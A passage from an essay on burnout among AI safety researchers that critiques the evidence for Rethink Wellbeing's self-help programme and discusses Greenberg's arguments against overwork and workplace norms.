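Of the 59 people who started, 8 dropped out and 3 did not complete the later questionnaire, so the average covers 48. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average falls to about 6.4 hours. The lack of an untreated comparison group is a more serious problem. People tend to join such a programme when they are struggling, and some would have felt better twelve weeks later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that leaving out the dropouts may make the results look better than they were, and that it did not assign participants at random.

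Rethink Wellbeing had hoped to run a randomised trial in 2024, but the trial described in its *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program* is not randomised. Participants choose one of four versions, know which one they are getting, and assess their own progress. Since every group receives some form of the programme, the trial can't show how people would have done without it.

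A much smaller gain could still justify the time. The programme takes 40 hours, at five hours a week for eight weeks, so a participant who really gained two hours a week would recover the time in 20 weeks. But eight more hours a week on Viktor's benchmark would help nobody, so he might benefit more from help deciding what to do. One doctoral student in technical AI safety said the 2025 programme had helped with "a very scary, big but good career decision", but didn't say whether the decision was to stay or leave.

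Other proposals aim to change what the field admires. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people can end up competing to work themselves hardest because they think their community will respect them for it. He argued that constant strain lowers output. Alertness prepares people for drastic action, but it harms body and mind when it is permanent. Athletes who care only about winning at the Olympics still rest and vary their training, and a runner who goes at full speed for a whole race gets injured or burns out.

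Greenberg also thinks alternating between frantic work and collapse is a bad strategy, even for someone who cares only about doing good. For example, a researcher who works 70 hours a week for six weeks and then manages only 15 a week for the next six averages 42.5, less than a colleague who works a steady 45.

Greenberg's comparison with sport is plausible, but it isn't evidence about research, and runners do sprint at the end of a race. Someone who expects superintelligence within six months might reasonably decide to exhaust herself now. If she is wrong, she will be exhausted in the years when people need her work most. Since hardly anyone can be that sure of the date, his advice is sensible for most researchers, including most of those with short timelines.

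Managers can discourage overwork by taking their own holidays, praising good results instead of late nights, and agreeing on working hours before someone starts. This should help the many people who can't switch off from work, but probably not someone who has already stopped trying. A relaxed office may even make it easier for Viktor to carry on with his benchmark.

Nobody has shown that leave, therapy groups or different norms reduce disengagement, retreat into pleasure, comfortable work or symbolic effort. Rethink Wellbeing's questionnaires measure mood, productivity and quality of life, so even a randomised trial that used them would not show whether participants had moved to work they believed in.
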